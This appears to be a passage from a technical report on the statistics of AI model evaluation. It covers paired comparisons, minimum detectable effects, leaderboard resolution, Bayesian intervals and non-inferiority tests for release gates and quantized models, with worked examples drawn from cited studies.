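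Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on a capability test of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval around the score by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most.

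Wang found that repeats help much more. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison with one answer per problem to be significant. Averaging over many answers per problem lowers this to 2–4 points. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues looked at one model's score, while Wang compared pairs of models. Pairing removes much of the variance between questions, so the variance between answers makes up more of what is left. Zhou and colleagues also used a low sampling temperature, while Wang found that the variance between answers dominates at more natural temperatures, where a model's choice of words is more random. Wang's result is more relevant to release gates because they compare two models, although neither study measured unwanted behaviours.

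The cost of new questions matters too. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the most precision for a fixed budget. Applied to a paired comparison, their formula becomes

K = √[(σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω² × (cost of a new question)/(cost of one more answer from each model)].

With Miller's inputs, the ratio of variances is 3, so ten answers per question is best only if a new question costs about 33 times as much as another pair of answers. That is plausible when experts write and check each question, but not when a model generates the prompts.

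Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove the variance between answers to the same question, because it changes the behaviour under study. If a prompt produces a harmful response one time in twenty, a model that always gives its most likely answer will usually appear safe on that prompt. Lower temperature can also increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, this variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4 because questions the model sometimes answered correctly become ones it always gets right or always gets wrong.

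### Small evaluations and the Bayesian alternatives

Miller's formula requires the questions, or groups of questions, to be independent. It also requires estimates of the three variances from earlier data with several answers per question. The formula relies on the *central limit theorem*, which states that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that evaluators should not rely on this theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions.

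In simulated evaluations with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions, down to the minimum tested of 3. The same problem appeared in paired comparisons and with grouped questions.

A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points would seldom change a release decision, but rare behaviours are a more serious problem. If the true rate is 1% and the developer uses 100 prompts, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. In most of the remaining cases the model shows no bad behaviour, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

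For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the *Wilson interval*, which calculates the variance from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate, or a Bayesian interval. The simplest Bayesian version treats all rates as equally likely before the evaluation. After k bad responses to n prompts, the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. With one bad response in 100, the usual interval runs from below zero to 3.0%, while both alternatives have an upper end of 5.4%. A gate that required the upper end to be below 4% would pass the model under the usual interval and block it under either alternative.

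This objection matters little when planning with Miller's formula, since detecting small changes takes hundreds or thousands of prompts anyway. It matters more when the developer analyses a small evaluation. A developer can sensibly use the formula for a first estimate of the sample size, then simulate many evaluations at assumed rates and apply the gate's exact rule to each. The share that passes at each rate gives the gate's operating characteristic without relying on the bell curve.

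When questions come in groups, the number of groups matters as well as the number of questions. Qiu built 95% intervals by resampling whole groups. These intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two code repositories, and never with a single repository, because a sample from one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Qiu got coverage much closer to 95% by widening the ordinary interval with a ρ estimated from other data.

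Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *HiBayES* (2025) that Miller's methods need too much data for expensive tests in which a model carries out long tasks. They instead use a *hierarchical model*, which estimates the success rates of all models, subject areas and tasks together. It assumes that the rates within a level come from a common distribution, so results in one area inform the estimates for the others. This *partial pooling* pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the average. According to the paper, the method gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

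One of their examples uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. Models tended to succeed on all of their attempts at a task or on none. A hierarchical statistical model with a separate success probability for each task fitted these results better than one without. This is further evidence that repeated attempts at the same task are poor substitutes for new tasks.

Partial pooling can understate the kind of failure a release gate is meant to catch. If a new model has become much worse in one category, such as flattery about medical decisions, and that category has few prompts, the method pulls its estimate towards the milder results in other categories. Pooling may still reduce the average error across categories. The result also depends on the *prior*, the distribution that the analyst assumes before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues answer that priors are at least explicit, so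 others can criticise them. For a release gate, the developer should also fix both the prior and the margin before the evaluation.

Their rule declares two models equivalent when the narrower of the two models' intervals lies within the wider one, which makes it unsuitable for a gate. Suppose the old model misbehaves on 250 of 5,000 prompts and the new one on 2 of 20. With the simple Beta calculation, the intervals are about 4.4–5.6% and 3–30%, so the rule calls the models equivalent even though the new one could misbehave several times as often. As with the difference test, testing on fewer prompts makes a pass more likely. A Bayesian gate could instead require a 95% probability that any worsening is smaller than the margin.

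### Fixed benchmark or wider population

Miller treats questions as a sample from a larger population, but an evaluator might care only about the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

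The best estimate is often about the same for both, but the standard error is not. For a fixed set, the variance between questions drops out, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same questions. In Miller's notation, the standard errors of the difference between two models are

fixed benchmark: √[(σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n]

wider population: √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n].

With the worked example's inputs and ten answers per question, the standard errors are 1.3 and 2.7 points, and the MDEs are 3.6 and 7.6 points. The developer can make the standard error for the fixed benchmark as small as it likes by collecting more answers per question.

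Keller and colleagues applied their methods to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Intervals based on the commonly used standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, were valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

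The study also tested *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. When the statistical model suited the data, it produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The method requires additional assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. Narrower intervals make a non-inferiority test easier to pass, so a developer using this method should commit to it before seeing the results.

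The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, but results varied more between questions. Adding new questions would therefore help more on the table task, while repeating questions would help more on the logic task.

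Researchers disagree about which target suits a comparison of two models. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, lists comparing two models on the same problems as a use of the fixed benchmark, and reserves the wider population for when the problems stand in for other tasks. Wang considers the fixed benchmark the wrong target for most evaluations, with exceptions such as a driving test whose questions are public.

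For most release gates, the wider population is the right target, because users will write prompts that are not in the test. A gate that used the fixed-benchmark error would be far too lenient. In the worked example with ten answers per question, if the new model is worse by exactly the margin across the wider population, a non-inferiority test using the 1.3-point error would pass it about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

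The fixed benchmark is appropriate when the requirement covers only the prompts in the set, for example a list of known attacks that the developer has promised to block. Passing is evidence only about those attacks. Even the larger standard error covers only prompts similar to those in the test, so neither formula accounts for differences between the developer's prompts and what users write.

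## Public leaderboards and the gaps they are too small to show

Developers seldom publish enough about their release evaluations for outsiders to check whether the samples were large enough. Public leaderboards are easier to check, because many of them release every model's result on every question. Most measure capability, but the sample-size arithmetic is the same for a behaviour rate. Researchers have audited several leaderboards and found that many gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than the test can reliably detect.

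### The 2020 audit

GLUE, a collection of tests of how well a model understands English, was a popular benchmark in 2020. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) asked whether GLUE's test sets were large enough to support the improvements researchers were claiming.

Card and colleagues estimated power by simulation. The analyst assumes a true difference in accuracy between two models and a rate of agreement, which is the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong. A computer then generates thousands of test sets with those properties and applies the planned significance test to each. The power is the share of results that are significant. To choose realistic rates of agreement, they studied the answers of ten strong models and found that the models' accuracy closely predicted their agreement.

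In one of their examples, which resembles a release decision, the new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, and the two agree on 90% of questions. A test with 500 questions has about 25% power to detect this difference, and a test with 2,000 questions has nearly 80%.

The table compares the MDE of several GLUE tests with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

| GLUE test | Questions | MDE | Average claimed improvement |
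|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| MNLI (the same, in several genres) | 9,796 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The three smallest tests could not reliably detect the improvements researchers were reporting on them. On WNLI the best model already scored 94.5%, so another model would have had to answer almost every question correctly to show a detectable gain. The smallest detectable gap also depends on how often the models disagree. SST-2 has fewer questions than RTE but can detect a smaller gap, because its best models were right about 97% of the time and so seldom disagreed.

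Card and colleagues also examined 57 claims of improvement on GLUE, most from papers that reported no significance test. They estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant.

Machine translation tests were better powered. Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. A typical test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of 1 BLEU point, although this estimate comes only from English–German translation. Human evaluations had much less power. In 69% of the comparisons that Card and colleagues collected from a 2019 conference, people rated 100 items or fewer, most often with three ratings per item. With typical variation between raters, that design is underpowered unless the systems differ by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

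The simulations depend on assumptions, so Card and colleagues checked them on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for which they had results on both practice and final questions. For 19 of 143 submissions, the practice results implied at least 80% power to detect an improvement over an earlier model. On the final questions, 14 of the 19 (74%) improved significantly over the earlier model. A pilot on similar prompts can therefore give a developer a usable estimate of the real evaluation's power.

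### How many questions a leaderboard would need

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turns the power calculation into a single number for each pair of models. The required sample is

N* = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × σ_D² / δ²,

where δ is the gap between the two models and σ_D² is the variance of their paired difference. The *resolution ratio* is q = N/N*, where N is the number of questions the benchmark has. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1.

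At a two-sided 5% level with 80% power, a gap is resolved when it is at least 2.80 standard errors. Statistical significance requires only 1.96. A gap of 1.96 to 2.80 standard errors is significant, but a repeat of the test would have less than 80% power to detect a true gap of that size.

Kotawala applied the method to five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tests from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. The ten pairs of models on each test gave 40 comparisons, of which 11 were unresolved.

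| Gap between the models | Pairs | Unresolved | Unresolved after correcting for 40 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1–2 points | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2–5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5–15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 | 14 |

The correction is needed because tests at the 5% level would find about two significant gaps by chance even if all 40 pairs were truly equal. The simplest one, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% among the 40 tests. This raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors and multiplies N* by 2.11. A developer who compares two models on 40 behaviours and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm would need the same increase.

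MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, has 12,032 questions, yet four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in its top ten were unresolved. The count rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects. One of the two additional gaps was 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 433 questions would have been enough to detect it, but the gap came mainly from particular subjects, which raised the requirement to 13,621. The higher figure applies only if the 14 subjects represent a wider range of subjects. Someone interested in only those 14 can treat the gap as established.

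These were older open models, but the problem also occurs with newer models. Kotawala compared four, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions. Of the three gaps between models ranked next to each other, one gap of 2.8 points was unresolved.

Models ranked next to each other on a crowded leaderboard have even closer scores. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) compared the overall scores that determine rank for 394 such pairs on the same version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three gaps passed an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, which is less strict than Kotawala's. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors. If that were the true gap, a fresh set of questions would reverse the order about 43% of the time.

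For a single pair, q contains no information beyond the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. It also depends on the observed gap, which may be far from the true one. q is a useful warning about a published ranking, but a developer planning a release gate should calculate N* from the smallest change that matters, which is known before the evaluation starts.

### One pair of models, step by step

HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. On its 10,042 questions, gemma-7b scored 82.47% and Llama-3-8B scored 82.02%. Kotawala gives the counts needed to calculate whether the test can distinguish the two models.

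1. **Disagreements.** Only gemma-7b was right on 295 questions, and only Llama-3-8B was right on 249. The discordance rate is 544/10,042, or 5.4%.
2. **Gap.** The difference in accuracy is (295 − 249)/10,042, or 0.46 points.
3. **Standard error.** Each question contributes a difference of 1, −1 or 0, so the variance is the discordance rate minus the square of the gap, which is 0.0542. Dividing by 10,042 and taking the square root gives 0.23 points.
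4. **Significance.** The gap is 1.97 standard errors, just above the threshold of 1.96, and the p-value is 0.049. An exact version of the test, which does not use the bell curve, gives 0.054.
5. **Required sample.** N* is 7.85 × 0.0542 divided by the square of 0.0046, which comes to 20,255 questions when the inputs are not rounded.
6. **Resolution ratio.** q is 10,042/20,255, or about 0.5.

HellaSwag's MDE for this pair is 0.65 points, so it has about half the questions needed to detect a gap of 0.46 points reliably. If the true gap is 0.46 points, a new set of 10,042 questions would produce a significant result only about half the time. A leaderboard that marked significant gaps could mark gemma-7b's or leave it unmarked, depending on which of two reasonable tests it used.

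Pairing already helps a great deal here: if the models had answered separate sets of questions, each would have needed about 109,000.

### A shortcut that halves the sample

Many power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons. If a calculator's answer already includes the variance of both models, you can adjust it for a paired comparison by multiplying it by 1 − ρ. Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results.

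In Kotawala's example, the models score 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, and the correct N* is 1,028. The shortcut multiplies 736 by 0.7 and gives 515, but 736 includes the variance of only one model's scores. When the models are close, the two variances are nearly equal, so leaving one out halves the answer. The unpaired formula with both variances gives about 1,470 questions per model, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives the correct N*. A developer who planned for 80% power but used 515 questions would have about 51% power.

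Kotawala attributes the figure of 736 to a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 statistics textbook and to two programs, G*Power and the pwr package for R. The attribution to pwr appears to be a mistake, because the package's function for comparing two proportions accounts for both variances and should return about 1,471. Developers should therefore check one case against the formula that includes both variances before relying on any calculator. The error does little harm when models are far apart, because the comparison then needs few questions even after the number is doubled.

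### Missed differences, wrong orders and exaggerated winners

Small evaluations are best known for missing real differences. In the running example, where the behaviour rate rises from 5% to 7%, a difference test with 500 prompts per model detects the rise only 38% of the time. Two other errors are easier to overlook because they produce a definite result.

One error is ranking two models in the wrong order. With 500 prompts per model, the worse model ties or beats the better one about 10% of the time. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured this error on real benchmarks. It tested methods that replace a large benchmark with a small selection of its questions, and checked how often the selection ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method with ten questions got the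 order right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 500 questions, many methods, including random selection, were right more than 90% of the time.

The other error is exaggeration. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the *exaggeration ratio*, or Type M (magnitude) error, as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. In a small study, an estimate must be large to be significant, so only estimates inflated by chance reach significance.

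The running example shows how large the effect can be. With 500 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. A significant result must therefore show a rise of at least 1.645 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points, which is already more than the true rise of 2. The average of all significant results is

δ + SE × φ(c) / [1 − Φ(c)],

where c is the distance from the true rise to the threshold, in standard errors. φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(c) is the area beyond it, which is the power. Here c is 0.31, the height is 0.380 and the power is 0.377, so the average is 2 + 1.5 × 1.01, or about 3.5 points. The test exaggerates the rise by a factor of about 1.75.

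| Prompts per model | Chance of detecting the 2-point rise | Smallest significant rise | Average significant rise | Chance that the worse model scores as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 23% |
| 500 | 38% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10% |
| 1,740 | 80% | 1.3 | 2.3 | under 1% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 0.8 | 2.0 | under 1% |

Exaggerated estimates can mislead a developer after a model has failed a gate. Suppose the developer retrains every model that fails the difference test at 500 prompts, then tests it again alongside the old model on fresh prompts. The measured rise will fall from 3.5 to 2 points on average even if the retraining did nothing. If the developer instead uses the 3.5-point estimate to plan the next evaluation, the formula gives about 630 prompts per model, which provides only 44% power to detect the true 2-point rise. Gelman and Carlin warn against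 using early results this way and recommend basing the assumed effect on outside evidence.

A non-inferiority test has the same fault in the opposite direction. With 500 prompts and a 2-point margin, an unchanged model passes only if it scores better than its predecessor by chance. The unchanged models that pass appear 1.3 points safer on average, and a developer could easily announce this difference as progress.

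A significant result can have the wrong sign, which Gelman and Carlin call a Type S (sign) error. Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Other research suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, 19% of significant results from a study of that size would have the wrong sign, and the average significant estimate would be about eight times too large.

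They find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%. Wrong signs are therefore rare among significant results in the running example. But if the behaviour rate rose only from 5% to 5.3%, a two-sided test with 500 prompts per model would be significant about 5.5% of the time, and about a quarter of those significant results would wrongly show an improvement.

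*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply in a psychology methods journal, argues that these measures do little to help researchers design studies or interpret results. It recommends testing against a minimum effect and reporting either the smallest estimate that could have been significant or an estimate corrected for bias. This advice suits release gates because a non-inferiority test already compares the result with a stated margin, and "this test could not have flagged a rise below 2.5 points" is easier to act on than an exaggeration ratio. The ratio is still useful for deciding how far to trust an estimate from a gate whose sample was too small.

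Choosing the best of many models exaggerates its score in the same way. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 173 systems, each a model and the software around it, tested on 500 programming tasks. Two systems shared the lead at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues repeatedly redrew the tasks and ranked the systems again, and estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Eleven other systems scored too close to the two leaders to be separated from them.

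Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated exaggeration of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest figures came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Halving the exaggeration takes about four times as many tasks. As a check, Xu and colleagues picked the top model on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The two scores differed by 2.4 points on average, and by 0.7 after their correction.

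A developer who picks a release candidate faces the same problem. If ten candidates all have a true behaviour rate of 5% and each answers its own 500 prompts, the lowest observed rate will be about 3.5%. Giving every candidate the same prompts reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. The developer can avoid it by choosing the candidate on one set of prompts and applying the release gate to its results on another set.

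Outsiders usually cannot tell how many candidates were tested. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release and published the best. The effect on the score depends on how similar the variants are, since identical ones offer no extra chances of a lucky score. In their scenarios, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

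### When a small benchmark is enough

Many decisions do not depend on close gaps, so a small benchmark can be enough for them. Yauney and colleagues found that ten questions, chosen by the best method they tested, were enough to rank models correctly at least 80% of the time when their MMLU-Pro scores differed by more than about 4 points. Small samples can also detect large changes in behaviour. At the published sycophancy rates for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, about 125 prompts per model would have been enough to tell them apart.

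However, the developer has to know beforehand that only large gaps matter. Successive versions of a model often have similar scores, and so do rival models of the same size. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, Yauney and colleagues found that 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for any method to rank reliably with 25 questions. A small benchmark can reproduce the overall ranking of a varied group of models quite well because most of its pairs are far apart. A high overall correlation is therefore poor evidence that the benchmark can compare an update with its predecessor.

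Another reply is that small benchmarks are informative when combined, and there is good evidence of this for general ability. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) used developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks to predict how models would rank on tests left out of the calculation. Using the full pool instead of a selected suite of ten raised the average rank correlation with the omitted tests from 0.804 to 0.839. They also found that weighting every benchmark equally can give near-duplicates too much influence.

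Combining benchmarks reduces noise less than you would expect from the total number of questions, because the smallest benchmark usually contributes most of the noise in an equally weighted average. In Yang and Chen's two-test example, the smaller test supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the variance. If a developer averages a 100-prompt deception test with a 10,000-prompt test of harmful answers, almost all the sampling error in the score comes from the deception test.

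Several small evaluations of the same behaviour can also be combined into an adequate one if the developer pools all the results. Four independent sets of 500 prompts per model, analysed together, have about 85% power to detect the rise from 5% to 7%. If a reader instead counts the significant results, only 1.5 of the four will be significant on average, and the evidence will look contradictory.

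Whether a release gate should test an average or each behaviour separately depends mainly on whether a change would affect every behaviour in the average. Suppose a developer tests ten behaviours, each on 500 prompts per model, and each occurs at a rate of 5%. If an update raises all ten rates by 2 points, a test of the average detects the change more than 99% of the time. If it raises only one rate by 2 points, the average rises by 0.2 points, and the same test detects the change about 12% of the time, compared with 38% for a separate test of that behaviour.

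## Deciding whether a compressed model may replace the original

Running a large language model is expensive, so developers often make a smaller or faster version of a model they have already released. The usual method is *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16. Because the compressed version is meant to save money, it doesn't have to improve on the original. The release decision should therefore depend on whether it is meaningfully worse, which calls for a non-inferiority test.

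A compressed model gets the same verdict as its original on most prompts, so a paired design saves many more prompts than it would when comparing unrelated models. The required number of prompts depends mainly on the discordance rate, which is the share of prompts where the two models' verdicts differ.

### McNemar's test

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared compressed versions of several open models with the originals. In one comparison, they gave the same 20,282 questions to Llama 3.3 70B and to a version that stores its attention cache, the model's working memory of the text so far, at 8-bit precision.

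| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Compressed right** | 11,139 | 395 |
| **Compressed wrong** | 453 | 8,295 |

Only the 848 questions on which the versions disagree provide evidence about which is better. Quinn McNemar's 1947 test therefore uses only these questions. If the two versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. On average, 424 of the 848 would then favour the original, with a standard deviation of √848 / 2, or 14.6. The actual count of 453 is about two standard deviations higher, and the exact probability of a count at least that high is 2.5% if the versions are equally good.

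The drop is (453 − 395) / 20,282, or 0.29 percentage points. The questions on which the versions agree affect its size because they count towards the denominator.

The same calculation works for a behaviour gate, with "showed the behaviour" in place of "wrong". The test has little power when few prompts are discordant, meaning that only one of the two models showed the behaviour. With four discordant prompts, the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 6.25%, even if the compressed model does worse on all four. A gate that blocks only at the 5% level therefore passes every model with fewer than five discordant prompts.

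Behaviour evaluations can be this small. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents keep to what they are authorised to do, has 45 paired scenarios. Its MDE is about 18.5 points if ten pairs are discordant and 42.4 points if all 45 are. *Qistas* (2026), a preregistered protocol for measuring fairness, enlarged its refusal test from 30 to 50 pairs after a power calculation. Even with 50 pairs, it can detect a three-to-one imbalance in refusals only if about 30 of them are discordant.

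### Combining several benchmarks into one decision

Kübler and colleagues ran most of their models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They left out the maths benchmark for the 70B model because a parsing fault gave even the original a score near zero. They propose three ways to turn the separate results into one decision:

- The *pooled test* adds up the disagreements from all benchmarks and applies McNemar's test once. Each question counts equally, so large benchmarks dominate.
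- The *max-drop test* takes the benchmark with the largest drop, measured in standard errors, and compares it with the largest drop that chance would produce across the same set of benchmarks.
- *Fisher's method* computes a p-value for each benchmark, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. If nothing has changed, the result follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

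In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was the most powerful when the compressed model did slightly worse on every benchmark, and the max-drop test was the most powerful when it did so on only one. The power of Fisher's method was between the two. Kübler and colleagues suggest flagging a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, which covers both kinds of damage but can raise the false-alarm rate to up to 15%.

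The table shows five of the paper's comparisons. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the measured drop plus 1.645 standard errors, as in a non-inferiority test.

| Version | Drop (points) | Discordance | Pooled p | Max-drop p | Fisher p | Upper limit on the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original run again | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.1 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.3 |
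| 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 2.1 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.5 |

The first row is one of four controls that should not affect quality. Kübler and colleagues reran the original 8B model with the same setup, with different serving software, on a single processor, and on older hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the verdicts changed, because rounding in long calculations depends on the order of the steps. Chance alone moved one benchmark's score by 0.53 points. None of the tests flagged any of the controls.

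These controls give the noise floor for this set-up, and it varies greatly between benchmarks. When the original model ran again, 328 of the 331 changed verdicts were on the maths benchmark. A developer should therefore measure the noise floor on its own prompts instead of using a figure from another evaluation.

The last row is the basis for the paper's best-known finding, that the tests can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation, but the evidence for that drop is weaker than the finding suggests. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate of the three tests at 5% requires a p-value below about 1.7%, and none of the three p-values is that low. If the true drop is 0.29 points, the pooled test on 20,282 questions detects it about 64% of the time. The MDE at 80% power is 0.36 points, which is still very small.

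The 8-bit weights illustrate the drawback of the any-of-three rule. The max-drop alarm came from GPQA, where 17 questions went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. This may be a real loss on difficult science questions, or a false alarm, since Kübler and colleagues applied the rule to 13 compressed versions.

A compressed model can be an acceptable replacement even when its drop in score is statistically significant. With a 1-point margin, a non-inferiority gate passes the 70B version in the last row, because the data rule out a drop larger than about half a point. If the margin is 2 points, the gate blocks only the 4-bit version in this table. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly worse model can still be worth using for its speed, but their tests don't set how much loss is acceptable.

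They also suggest shortening the test by dropping questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong. They identified these questions in MMLU-Pro by running the original ten times with some randomness. This removed almost half the questions and kept 86–89% of the disagreements in two later comparisons. The method is risky for a behaviour gate because it removes prompts on which the original never misbehaves, and a compressed model may start to misbehave on those. The developer would also have to rescale the margin, since removing half the prompts roughly doubles the measured difference.

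### Planning from the discordance rate

As in the HellaSwag comparison, the variance of the paired difference on one prompt is ρ − δ², where ρ is the discordance rate and δ is the true difference between the two behaviour rates. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, drop the small δ² term to get a simple upper bound for m prompts:

MDE ≤ (z_{α/2} + z_β) × √(ρ / m).

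With 10% discordance, 500 prompts, a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √(0.10/500), or 4.0 percentage points. With 5% discordance, it is 2.8 points. The formula assumes that prompts are independent and that each model always gives the same response to the same prompt. The developer has to choose the discordance rate, ρ, before the evaluation, preferably on the high side.

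Zhuang and colleagues illustrate the bound by comparing 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four models on four benchmarks, with 500 questions per comparison. The largest of the 16 differences was 3.2 points, which is above the minimum detectable effect if discordance is 5% but below it if discordance is 10%. They could not calculate the discordance rate or run McNemar's test because they had not kept the results for individual questions.

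Using the MDE as the threshold for a measured difference is also too strict, because a difference below the MDE can still be significant. At 10% discordance, a 3.2-point difference is 2.3 standard errors and would be significant if it were the only comparison. But 16 independent comparisons of unchanged models have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one difference that extreme.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides better planning values from 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median discordance rate was 14% for community-made versions of models from 2023 and 5% for one vendor's newer releases. The rate also varied by benchmark, but difficulty did not predict it. The median was 14% on MMLU and 5% on GPQA, which is harder, so GPQA needs about a third as many questions for the same margin.

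For rare behaviours, the models' failure rates limit the discordance. If each model misbehaves on 5% of prompts, the two can disagree on at most 10%, or about 9.5% if their failures are independent. Planning for 10% discordance therefore covers the worst case, and a small pilot may justify a much lower figure. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, assuming 10% discordance could be far too optimistic.

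### Non-inferiority and equivalence

An *equivalence test* checks that the compressed model is neither worse nor better than the original by more than the margin. The standard method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each direction. The model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin, for example between −2 and +2 points.

For most unwanted behaviours an improvement is welcome, so a non-inferiority test is enough. An equivalence test suits measures where a change in either direction can be a problem, such as refusal rate. A compressed model that refuses fewer requests may be complying with dangerous ones, and one that refuses more may be turning away legitimate users.

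When there is no true difference, the numbers of prompts needed for 80% power are

non-inferiority: (1.645 + 0.842)² × ρ / margin²

equivalence: (1.645 + 1.282)² × ρ / margin².

The second value in the equivalence formula is larger because the model must pass both tests. To pass both 80% of the time, it can fail each only 10% of the time, and 1.282 is the value for 90% power.

| Discordance | MDE with 500 prompts (two-sided) | Non-inferiority, 2-point margin | Equivalence, 2-point margin |
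|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.0 points | 390 prompts | 540 prompts |
| 5% | 2.8 | 770 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 1,550 | 2,140 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 3,090 | 4,280 |

The first row is close to the noise floor that Kübler and colleagues found in three of their four controls. At that level, even an unchanged model needs about 390 prompts to pass reliably.

Singh publishes similar tables for equivalence but uses a z-value of 0.842 where the formula requires 1.282. The resulting samples give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%, and the correct sample sizes are about 1.39 times larger. For example, MMLU with a 2-point margin requires about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164.

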